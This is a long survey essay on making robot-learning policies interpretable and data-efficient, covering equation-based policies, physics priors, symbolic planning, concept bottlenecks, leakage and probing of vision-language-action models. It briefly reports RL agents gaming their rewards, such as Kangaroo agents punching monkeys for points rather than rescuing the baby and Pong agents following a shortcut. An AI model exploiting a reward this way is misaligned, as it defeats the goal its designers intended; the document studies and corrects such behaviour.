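In *SD-DPC*, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026) train a policy that is a sum of candidate terms instead of a neural network. The trained policy might be as short as −12θ − 3ω. The program simulates the policy for a number of steps, using equations fitted with a form of SINDy, and calculates how each coefficient affects the control objective. It then adjusts the coefficients and regularly deletes the small ones. On three benchmark control problems, these policies stayed within their limits in almost every test. When the same terms were instead fitted to copy a neural policy, tracking errors were up to ten times larger, and the copy violated the limits around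 an obstacle. This supports the objection to distillation that the best small policy may follow a different strategy from the network's.

A policy this short also makes some safety questions easy to answer. With the policy −12θ − 3ω, an error of up to 0.01 in the measured angle changes the action by at most 0.12. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa derive a general version of this bound from the coefficients that remain.

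### Building in the laws of mechanics

A robot arm has many joints that affect one another, so a short list of terms rarely describes it well. Engineers can still build in the general law that rigid arms obey:

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) = τ

Here q stands for the joint angles, M for the arm's inertia, c for forces that arise from its motion, g for gravity and τ for the torques at the joints. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) reviews many methods that use this structure. In one of them, the deep Lagrangian network (DeLaN), neural networks estimate the inertia and the potential energy from the joint angles, and the program derives the rest from the laws of mechanics.

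This saves data because the networks do not have to learn the effect of speed. In DeLaN, the equation determines how the forces change with velocity, whereas an ordinary network trained on slow movements has no sound basis for predicting fast ones. DeLaN's structure also guarantees positive inertia, which rules out physically impossible predictions. In simulated tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-link swing-up task, DeLaN performed better than an unstructured network and needed fewer samples.

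The result is only partly interpretable. An engineer can compute the inertia in any pose and check that it rises when the arm stretches out, but a neural network still produces the numbers. Friction has to be modeled separately, and researchers have added several kinds of friction models in experiments on real arms.

Another approach starts with a simple formula and trains a network to correct its errors. TossingBot, a real robot arm that throws objects into boxes, calculates the release speed from the equation for a thrown ball. A network then adjusts the speed for effects such as air resistance and an off-centre grip. TossingBot threw more accurately this way than with either the formula or a network alone, though only the formula is readable.

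Piccinini and colleagues cite a SINDy-style model that tracked the changing dynamics of a physical SCARA robot, a type of factory arm. That test covered only the model, not a policy trained inside it. The SINDy-RL results all come from simulators, and published trials of the model and policy together on a physical robot are hard to find. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2025) describes a more cautious design, in which the policy trains in the original environment and the equations supply extra practice data. A wrong equation should do less harm in this design, but the policy needs more trials.

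### Planning with facts and skills

Equations suit smooth motion, but many tasks also have a structure that people would describe in words. Symbolic models represent the world as a set of facts, or predicates, that are either true or false. Each of the robot's skills has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which hold once it has succeeded. A model for inserting a plug might include these entries:

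| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Gripper is empty | Drawer is open |
| Grasp plug | Gripper is empty, drawer is open | Robot holds plug |
| Align plug | Robot holds plug | Plug is in line with socket |
| Insert plug | Robot holds plug, plug is in line with socket | Plug is in socket |

If the plug is in a closed drawer, a planner can chain all four skills, even if the robot has never carried them out in that order. People can read and check the plan before the arm moves.

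Such rules save data because each one depends on only a few of the facts. With ten true-or-false facts there are 1,024 possible states, and a rule with two preconditions applies in 256 of them. The robot can learn the rule once instead of relearning it for every combination of the other eight facts.

In the robotic versions that Zhang and colleagues describe, a neural network uses the camera image to classify each fact as true or false. A plan is only as reliable as these classifications. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the network classifies each one correctly 99% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 82% of the time, assuming independent errors. The skills are often neural networks too, as in NEXUS, so the plan doesn't show how the arm will move.

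SDRL, a system that Daoming Lyu and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to make a learning agent both interpretable and sample-efficient. A symbolic planner proposes a sequence of subtasks, neural networks learn to carry them out, and their results guide the next plan. Each completed subtask earns its own reward, so learning can begin long before the agent finishes the whole task. This was useful in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. The agent needed less practice, but people first had to write a symbolic description of the game.

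### A world model with given rules

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules more directly. In its concept-grounded world model (CGWM), the latent state is a list of named facts, such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2". A neural network estimates from an image how true each fact is. People supply the complete rules for how the world changes, so the network doesn't learn them. Under one rule, an agent that moves right enters the next cell unless that cell contains a wall.

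Each recorded attempt has only a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and the facts in individual images are unlabelled. The rules supply the rest of the training signal. The program estimates the facts in one image, applies the rules and compares the result with its estimate for the next image. It also penalises impossible states, such as an agent inside a wall.

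Written rules can mislead training. Under one such rule, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly by predicting that the agent is nowhere. Andreoni's group prevented this by using violations of the rule to correct the network's estimate of the wall but not its estimate of the agent's position. Without this safeguard, the network recognised the facts poorly.

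CGWM was tested on two kinds of grid puzzle. With only 50 recorded attempts, it identified the facts almost perfectly. To plan, it looked at the first image and then worked out every move from the rules. In one puzzle, the agent slides across ice until it hits an obstacle. With a limit of 20 moves, CGWM solved every test case, while a version of LeWM adapted to predict rewards solved 69%. When the limit was reduced to the length of the shortest possible solution, CGWM still solved every case and LeWM solved 3.6%. In the other puzzle, the researchers changed a door so that it opened and closed at every step. CGWM still solved most cases after they replaced its rules without retraining the network.

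LeWM received a reward signal for every image and could look again after every five moves, but it had to use recordings to learn the rules that CGWM was given in advance. The comparison therefore shows how valuable correct rules are, not that a symbolic model learns them from less data. The training method also mattered, since another system with the same rules and labels recognised only some of the facts.

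Andreoni and colleagues state three assumptions: people know all the rules, a single image shows every relevant fact, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Plug insertion violates all three. Nobody has exact rules for friction at the rim, the gripper may hide the plug from the camera, and two attempts that look identical can end differently. They suggest learning missing rules from data, but warn that when knowledge is weaker, a network may satisfy the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to the facts.

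### Where equations and rules fail

A wrong library can produce an equation that looks reasonable. If the engineer in the pendulum example had left out sin θ, SINDy could have used −9.8θ instead, which fits small swings very well. With the pendulum upright, the true gravity term is zero, but this one gives about −31. An opaque network can be just as wrong, but a short equation may inspire more trust. Because the equation is readable, someone who knows mechanics would probably notice the missing sine, but anyone else would have to test the model near the top to find the error.

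The choice of coordinates matters as much as the choice of terms. A camera might record the pendulum's horizontal and vertical position instead of its angle. The same motion then needs more complicated equations, which SINDy may not find. Li and colleagues advise engineers to convert readings to the natural coordinates first, which requires knowing what those are.

Libraries also grow quickly with the number of readings. A library of terms with up to two factors has 28 terms for the cart-pole, which has five readings and one action, and 253 for a seven-joint arm, counting angles, velocities and torques. For a small black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, it has about 8.4 million, and no single term represents whether the plug is tilted. An encoder can compress the image first, but then the equations describe latent variables, and readers face the same problem as with other latent world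 models.

Contact is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a plug moves freely for 14 cm and then meets 20 newtons of resistance within a millimetre. A short polynomial can't stay at zero for the whole approach and then rise so steeply, so the force it predicts will start too early or be too weak. Arora's group still got good results on a task in which a car sometimes hits a wall, and engineers can add known friction laws to the library. But Piccinini and colleagues regard contact, backlash (play between gears) and robots with many moving parts as open problems for SINDy.

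### Human knowledge in place of samples

Most remedies for these failures involve building more prior knowledge into the program. For example, Li and colleagues note that standard SINDy can't easily discover the full equations of a four-rotor drone, so they supply the known equations of a rigid body and fit only the unknown forces and turning moments. This is sensible engineering, but a small number of flights is enough partly because the method starts from established mechanics, as well as because the algorithm is efficient.

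None of the four data budgets includes this contribution. SINDy-RL's count of interactions leaves out the work of choosing the library, the coordinates and the bounds on the state, and CGWM's 50 attempts leave out the work of writing the rules. A fair comparison would at least report how long this work took and how many libraries or sets of rules people tried before one worked. Each failed library may also have used additional trials.

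Some of this knowledge takes much less effort per robot to build in. The laws of mechanics apply to every rigid arm, so engineers can reuse the same work across thousands of robots, whereas a rule about one particular door may be useless in the next building. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, recall the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which make good use of more data and computing power tend to overtake those with built-in human knowledge. This is a serious objection to hand-written rules for household robots, which meet objects that nobody planned for. It carries less weight for a machine with five well-understood sensors and only a few hundred trials, where an engineer who knows the right terms to include can reduce the data needed and avoid having to interpret a network.

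## Policies that decide through named concepts

SINDy's equations need sensors that measure the right quantities, and CGWM needs people to write down every rule of the world. A concept bottleneck policy asks for less. One network translates each camera image into a short list of named facts, and the policy chooses its action from that list alone. Nobody has to supply the rules, because the agent learns what to do with the facts by trial and error. In symbols,

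π(s) = f(g(s))

where g turns the state s into concepts and f turns the concepts into an action. In DoorKey, a grid puzzle, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Here g outputs 12 concepts, including the positions of the agent, key and door, whether the door is open, and whether the way is clear in each direction. Two images with the same 12 values always get the same response from f. If the agent walks into a closed door, an engineer can check whether g had wrongly listed it as open.

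In many of these systems f is a small neural network, so a reader can see which facts were available to the policy but not how it combined them. Engineers can make that step readable too by using a decision tree for f.

### A label for every state

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained both halves together by minimising a joint loss:

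L = L_RL + λL_C

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward. The second, weighted by λ, measures how far g's outputs are from the correct labels. The agents played tag, using concepts such as which opponent to chase and whether that opponent was within range. The concept policies trained more stably and in fewer steps than ordinary networks. This is plausible because the labels give g something to learn from at every step, including the many without a reward.

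The bottleneck may reduce the number of robot trials needed, but the second term requires a correct label for every state the agent visits. A simulator can supply these labels automatically, but a person has to label images from a real robot's camera. If training takes 4 million steps and each image takes 10 seconds to label, the labelling would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

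### Choosing which states to label

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, set out to reduce the number of labels. Their method divides a fixed budget of labels into rounds. For DoorKey, it had 300 labels and two rounds of 150. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and keep each state with a probability of 0.1, until there are 1,500 candidates. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so spacing them out gives a more varied set.
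2. Train five independent concept networks on the labels collected so far.
3. Score each candidate by how much the five networks disagree about it, and request labels for the 20 with the highest scores. Retrain the five networks and repeat until the round's labels run out.
4. Train g on all the labels.
5. Freeze g and train f with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy then collects the candidates for the next round.

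For concepts that fall into categories, the disagreement score is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c]

where N is the number of networks and the square bracket equals 1 if network i predicts category c and 0 otherwise. If three of the five networks predict an open door and two a closed one, the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is zero, and a label would probably add little. For continuous concepts, such as the angle of a pole, the score is the variance of the five predictions.

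Spreading the budget over several rounds matters because an untrained agent rarely opens the door, so its early images contain few open doors. When Ye's group used the whole budget in one round, the reward for balancing a pole from images fell from 100% of the maximum to 53%. On DoorKey, the reward fell from 99% to 78%.

The table gives rewards as a percentage of the reward an agent earned when given the true concepts directly. The "simpler method" column shows the best result from three other ways to use the same budget, such as labelling random states.

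| Task | Labels | LICORICE | Best simpler method | Joint loss, unlimited labels | LICORICE with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing from images | 500 | 100% | 36% | 100% (4 million labels) | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 89% | 100% (4 million) | 83% |
| Grid with moving obstacles | 300 | 99% | 99% | 97% (1 million) | 88% |
| Boxing (Atari) | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% (15 million) | 22% |
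| Pong (Atari) | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% (10 million) | 13% |

At 10 seconds per image, the 300 labels for DoorKey would take a person 50 minutes instead of five years. That estimate is a little low, because each label covers all 12 concepts, so the person would have to answer 3,600 questions. Ye's group took the labels from the games' source code or memory rather than from human labellers, who would make more mistakes.

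LICORICE also does not reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. Its agents trained for 1 to 15 million steps. A robot taking 10 actions a second would need more than four and a half days of continuous movement to complete the 4 million steps used for DoorKey.

High reward was poor evidence that the concepts were right. With only 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may have been small, since the concepts have hundreds of possible values and being off by one counted as an error. But anyone using the concept values to explain a move would usually have read wrong numbers. With 5,000 labels, the error fell to 24% and the reward hardly changed, so the extra labels mainly improved interpretability.

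### Getting a machine to write the labels

The last column of the table shows the results when labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, replaced the perfect labels. GPT-4o did reasonably well on the two grid puzzles and badly elsewhere. Exact pixel positions were especially hard to label, and so were speeds, which require comparing several images. Even on DoorKey, GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. More labels didn't reliably help. In Boxing, the reward was 34% with 1,000 labels and 22% with 3,000. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, so the column is better evidence of which concepts are hard to label than of how well current models can label them.

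*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system in which one model lists the features that matter and another writes a program to measure them. The program works on images that a segmentation tool has divided into objects, so it can calculate a position from the object's outline instead of having a model estimate it by eye. Running the program at every training step would be about 20,000 times too slow, so the researchers used it to label 7,000 images and trained a small network to imitate it. Decision trees that used these features performed nearly as well as image-based networks on a skiing game, a grid world and a driving simulator.

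The small network was accurate on most features, but the researchers measured that accuracy against the program's own output. If the program confused the skier with a decoration, the network could copy the mistake and still get a perfect score. A few human labels would help catch such errors. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes using a small number of human labels to refine machine-labelled concepts.

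### A hidden shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for concept bottlenecks. Its agents, SCoBots, use two layers of concepts. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to act on these concepts, and VIPER then copies it into a decision tree.

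The researchers read the tree for Pong and found that it moved the paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, so the agent can use either one to position its own paddle.

Image-based networks trained on the same game had apparently learned a similar shortcut. Maps of which pixels affected their output highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible but didn't show how much the networks depended on the opponent. When Delfosse's group made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, both the networks and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play.

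The researchers corrected the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, and SCoBots without that concept learned to play both versions of the game. This took far less human effort than marking the ball in thousands of images would have, although the agent had to be able to practise again.

The bottleneck did not prevent the shortcut, because the opponent's position is a legitimate concept. The list of concepts alone would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers could see it because f was a tree, but they could have missed it in a LICORICE agent, where f is a network.

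Reading a policy can also expose a badly chosen reward. In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby, but the agents learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because that earns more points. Delfosse's group used the existing concepts to add a reward based on the distance to the baby, and the new agents completed the level.

These agents received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. In a test with 5% of objects missing and positions off by a few pixels, scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo, but the test used neural versions of the agents, not the trees.

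### Correcting a concept during a run

A person can also overwrite a wrong concept while the agent is running, and f will immediately choose an action again using the corrected value. To test this, Ye's group randomly changed each category with a probability of 0.2, which greatly reduced the reward. The reward recovered gradually as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, changing only the "door open" concept changed the agent's move.

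The errors in this test were artificial, and a program corrected them. Zabounidis's group studied more natural errors, which arose because they trained their tag players in simulation and then ran them on four small wheeled robots that moved differently. Correcting the concepts reduced the resulting mistakes. Such corrections require no retraining, but each one fixes only a single decision and requires someone to be watching.

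### Concepts that carry extra information

Corrections work only if each concept represents what its name describes. Suppose the list has a concept for "door is open" but none for the door's colour, and g outputs 0.95 for an open red door and 0.85 for an open blue one. A reader would take both to mean "open", but f could learn to treat the two doors differently. Outputting 0.85 instead of 0.95 raises the concept loss by about 0.11. With λ at 0.01, this adds only 0.001 to the joint loss, so almost any gain in reward from knowing the colour would outweigh it. If a person then corrects the blue door's value from 0.85 to 1, f may respond as if the door were red.

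Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define its main form using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

The learned concept ĉ carries more information about the right answer y than the true concept c does. In one test, the answer was yes whenever at least one of two concepts was true. With λ at 0.01, the network's value for the first concept tracked the answer more closely than the concept it was named after.

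Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to weak supervision, missing concepts and representations that can hold too much detail. Their safest design trains g on labels alone and rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. LICORICE similarly freezes g while f learns and passes on only the most likely category. An earlier paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), argues that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. Rounding alone is not enough, because if reward can still alter g, the network could output a false "no" for one concept as a code for something else.

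It is less clear how much leakage matters in practice. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested agents trained with a joint loss by replacing all their concept estimates with the true values at every step. Performance fell only slightly, though it should have fallen sharply if the agents had relied on hidden signals. This is reassuring, but the result comes from one simulated game. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage, partly because forcing every decision through an incomplete list of concepts can make a model much less accurate. For a robot that people need to check, this seems a better reason to extend the list than to accept hidden signals.

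### When the list is missing something

A missing concept has the same effect as the merged doors in a latent world model: f must treat the red door and the blue one alike, however long it trains. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the resulting loss of return:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest difference in any action's Q-value between two states that share the same concepts. The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.97, it allows a loss of 22, while a successful plug insertion is worth at most 1. But it does show that a good concept list separates states whose actions have different consequences.

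Their algorithm, DRS, searches a large bank of candidate concepts for the small set that does this best. It needs estimates of the Q-values, which normally come from a policy that engineers have already trained, so it saves human effort but does not reduce the practice the agent needs. When g made no errors, the concepts DRS chose did poorly on Pong but beat those chosen by simpler methods on the other four tasks, including Boxing and a blood glucose simulator. Corrections during a run also improved their results more.

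Raman's group found on a grid puzzle that more accurate concepts reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given reward, while a longer list of concepts raised the reward the agent could eventually reach. The length of the list therefore controls approximation error, as the choice of terms does in SINDy, and labelling effort affects how quickly the agent learns.

Zabounidis's group offered another remedy, an extra channel that passes unnamed information from the image to f. Nobody can correct errors in this unnamed information. The group discouraged duplication of the concepts in this channel, but accepted that widening it makes the policy less interpretable.

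### Tests on real robots

Grid worlds and Atari games have a few clearly drawn objects and exact labels, so results from them are weak evidence about how a method would work in a cluttered kitchen. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests on a physical arm. A language model proposed concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and people removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to see. GPT-5.1 then labeled each concept true or false in selected images. The researchers used these labels to train a concept layer on top of a pretrained image network, and a decision tree that picks the next skill, such as opening the fridge or pouring.

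Training needed little data and took less than two minutes. Each task had five recorded runs and 35 to 55 machine-labelled images, because one label covered all 50 frames recorded at the start of a skill. The table shows how far each method got, on average, before it first chose the wrong skill. All three methods used the current and previous images.

| Task | Skills in sequence | Vision-language model choosing directly | Linear model on the same concepts | ConceptTree |
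|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 9 | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 7 | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Serving cola | 9 | 20% | 87% | 95% |
| Making coffee | 11 | 5% | 18% | 37% |

The readable policy did much better than the opaque one here, but the test was easier than it looks. Each task always used the same skills in the same order, so a script that ran them in that order would have scored 100%. After a wrong choice, the researchers had the robot carry out the correct skill before continuing. The results mainly show how well each method could recognise from images which step of a known sequence it had reached.

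The five runs do not include training the skills, which are neural networks learned with HIL-SERL. Each skill took roughly an hour of practice on the real arm, plus the usual demonstrations and corrections. As with NEXUS, a reader can check why the robot decided to pour, but not what movements it will make while pouring.

One of the corrections also shows how a concept's name can mislead readers. The robot chose to open the microwave door when it should have closed it, since the bread was already inside. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, which most people would read as a weak yes, but it was below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the branch for no. Setting the value to 1 fixed the choice, but a reader who saw only the concept values might not have noticed anything wrong.

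The coffee task was the hardest because its stages look alike. In tests on recorded images, the researchers allowed deeper trees and trained the concept layer to predict the right skill as well as the concepts. Raising the weight on skill prediction from 0 to 1 increased the score from 44% to 80%. Some of that gain could be leakage, since the extra training pushes the concept values to encode information about the skill, even if it is unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

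*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts to reduce the practice an agent needs. A vision-language model marks the relevant objects in each image, and the policy network learns to reproduce these marks as a side task. The agent gets extra reward based on how accurately it does this, which steers its exploration towards those objects. The method worked well despite wrong marks, explored efficiently on five simulated tasks and reached 80% success on a real robot arm. However, the agent's actions don't have to depend on the marked objects, so the policy is still an unreadable network.

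## Large pretrained robot models and attempts to read them after training

Each skill in ConceptTree's kitchen tasks took roughly an hour of practice on the real arm, and a new task would often need new skills. Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) do most of the training in advance. They train one large network on recordings from many robots and tasks, then adapt it to each new task with a few demonstrations. Nobody can read such a network directly, so researchers use tools to study it after training.

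### How a VLA turns images into movements

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. The model divides the camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. It represents each piece, or token, as a vector, and a stack of layers updates these vectors by combining information from different tokens. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion weights, about 4 billion of which began as the vision-language model Gemma 3.

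Developers then have to get movements out of a network built to produce text. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, describes each movement with seven numbers, rounds each number to one of 256 levels, and predicts the levels as if they were words. The π models instead add a smaller network, the action expert, which uses the large network's vectors to generate a chunk of movements at once (50 in π0.5, an earlier version).

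The action expert learns by flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write as

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here x₁ is the demonstrated movement, x₀ is random noise, and t is between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture xₜ and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. If the demonstrated value is 0.1 and the noise is 0.9, then at t = 0.5 the expert receives 0.5 and should predict −0.8. To produce a movement, the expert starts from new noise and repeatedly shifts it a small step in the direction it predicts.

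Flow matching suits demonstrations that vary. The connector networks apparently learned to stand still because the movements in a back-and-forth search average to zero. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to a movement in either direction.

A new action expert starts with random weights, and its early errors can damage what the vision-language model has already learned. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a common remedy. The developers first block the expert's training signal from reaching the vision-language model, then train both together. Finally, they fine-tune the combined model for each deployment task on a small set of demonstrations to adapt it to the particular robot, cameras and objects.

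### Why a few demonstrations can be enough

A network trained from scratch has to learn both what a plug looks like and how to insert it from the same 50 demonstrations. A pretrained model can already recognise objects and move a gripper towards them, so fine-tuning mostly selects and adjusts existing behaviour. Pretraining therefore narrows the range of policies that training is likely to reach, much as symmetry does, and leaves the weights just as hard to read.

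*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this account. It compares a version of π0 before and after fine-tuning on DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Almost all of the largest changes inside the network involved the codes for movements, while its associations with ordinary words changed only modestly.

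The robot recordings seem to matter more than the web data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes tests in which π0.5's developers left out one kind of training data at a time. Data from other robots and places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

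The survey also collects the data figures from developers' papers:

| System | Pretraining | Demonstrations per new task |
|---|---|---|
| ACT (2023) | none | 50 |
| TinyVLA (2024) | images and text | about 50 |
| VLA-0 (2025) | images and text | 100 |
| MemER (2025) | images, text and robot data | 50 |
| π0.7 (2026) | images, text, robot data and human video | none for the tasks tested |

The number of demonstrations per task hardly fell between ACT and MemER, but the tasks became harder. ACT learned fine two-handed skills in a fixed setting, whereas MemER learned tasks in which the robot has to remember what it saw minutes earlier. Because the tasks differed, the figures don't show that pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for the same task.

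The last row needs some care too. π0.7 can operate an espresso machine without extra training for that task, but its training data included recordings made by earlier models, some of them specialised through reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, it folded a T-shirt on a type of robot never trained on laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It needed a person to coach it through the steps in words before it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes replacing the robot demonstrations with a single video of a person doing the task.

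Pretraining datasets have grown much larger. In 2022, RT-1, a predecessor of VLAs, used about 130,000 recorded attempts. π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024, and LingBot-VLA used about 20,000 hours in 2026. LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its developers increased the amount from 3,000 hours. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 adds 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Kadam and Parsa complain that many papers report their training data in incompatible units or not at all.

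Pretraining saves data overall only if the model is used for enough tasks. Suppose a demonstration takes a minute and pretraining cuts the number needed per task from 300 to 50. Each new task then saves a little over four hours, so 10,000 hours of pretraining data would be offset after 2,400 tasks. A company that sells robots to many customers could reach that number, but a factory that only needs a robot to insert one type of connector would save data only if someone else had already released a suitable model.

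The use of human labels has grown as well. During training, π0.7 receives a description of each recording's quality so that it can learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them. People scored the recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked segments with mistakes. When the robot is working, its operators ask the model for high quality and no mistakes.

### Will scale replace hand-built structure?

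Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), argues that the "bitter lesson" that scale beats built-in human knowledge is proving true in robotics. Language models improved mainly through larger datasets and better training while their architecture changed little, and he expects robots to improve the same way. His main evidence is GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI whose pretraining included first-person human video and recordings of people steering robots. It can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

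If Vedder is right, the equations, symbols and concept lists of the previous sections are temporary aids. But he concedes that robotics is "science rich and data poor", with nothing like the internet to draw on. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) contrasts the roughly 300 trillion tokens of good public text with robot data, which usually requires a robot and a person to steer it. Steering is clumsy, operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

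The largest figures above are small compared with Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap. Twenty thousand hours is ten years of full-time work for one operator, which a well-funded company can easily afford, but it is only 2.3 years of continuous recording.

More data doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with unfamiliar settings. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) tested Octo, a model trained on 800,000 recorded attempts at robot tasks, in an industrial simulation. Its performance fell sharply even though the task and images differed little from those in its training data.

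Vedder proposes to solve the shortage by rebuilding real scenes in traditional simulators and letting robots practise there. These simulators run on hand-written laws of mechanics, so his plan would move much of the human knowledge from the policy to its training environment rather than eliminate it.

### Decodable information that the policy doesn't use

If large networks do take over, people will need ways to check them. Engineers can probe VLAs as they do latent world models. A linear probe estimates a quantity ζ from a layer's vector of activations z:

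ζ ≈ w · z + b

Fitting a probe's parameters w and b requires recordings with known values of ζ, but no new robot trials. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses such probes to monitor π0.5 while it runs.

As with world models, a probe may find information that the policy never uses. Suppose the last layer contains two numbers, one for the position of the nearest bowl and one for the object named in the instruction, and the policy gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0 when it computes the arm's movement. A probe recovers the named object perfectly, but changing that number has no effect on the movement.

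Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real VLAs in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They fine-tuned the models on scenes in which the robot always had to pick up the same object, then named a different object that was also visible and within reach. They also tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which predict future images as well as actions. The table shows which object each policy went for.

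| Policy | Setting | Object named in the instruction | Usual object for that scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The probes read the vectors that represent the instruction, so they may have done little more than recover the object's name from it. Their accuracy still rules out the possibility that the models had lost the instruction altogether.

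The policies also responded to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 98% to 65% on these simulated tasks, and from 98% to 12% on another set where the scene alone doesn't reveal the task.

The fine-tuning data probably caused these failures. When every scene has one target, a policy can ignore the object's name and still match every demonstration, just as the Pong agents could follow the opponent instead of the ball. Jiang's group found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal organisation from the named object towards the identity of the scene, but they don't claim that this shift caused the failures.

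A small number of demonstrations can therefore produce a high score without teaching the robot to follow instructions. The simulated test had ten scenes with six objects in each. At 50 demonstrations per target, covering one target per scene takes 500 demonstrations, and covering all six takes 3,000. Engineers could probably manage with fewer than 3,000, but some of the apparent data saving came from using only one target per scene, so the robot never had to choose between objects.

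### Changing activations to find what matters

Activation patching tests whether the policy uses a piece of information. Researchers run the model once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with one layer's activations copied from the correct run. If the predicted movement gets closer to the demonstration, that layer carries information that affects the action.

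Wulff and Cangelosi applied this and a faster approximation to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 recorded moments from simulated tasks. Swapping "left" and "right" had an especially strong effect, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. The instruction mattered mainly in early layers of GR00T's action module, but in π0.5 it mattered in the earliest layers and some later ones. Swapping directions in GR00T barely altered the overall pattern of activations but changed the output greatly. The fast approximation was reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5, so engineers can't assume a tool validated on one VLA will work on another.

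In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) went further and replaced activations throughout an attempt. They studied five VLAs in more than 420,000 simulated attempts. A probe identified the kind of prompt a model had received, such as a normal or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model had connected the words to the right object. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

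In the main test, the researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, it did so in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks swapped roles. They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. With the inserted activations, the gripper went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

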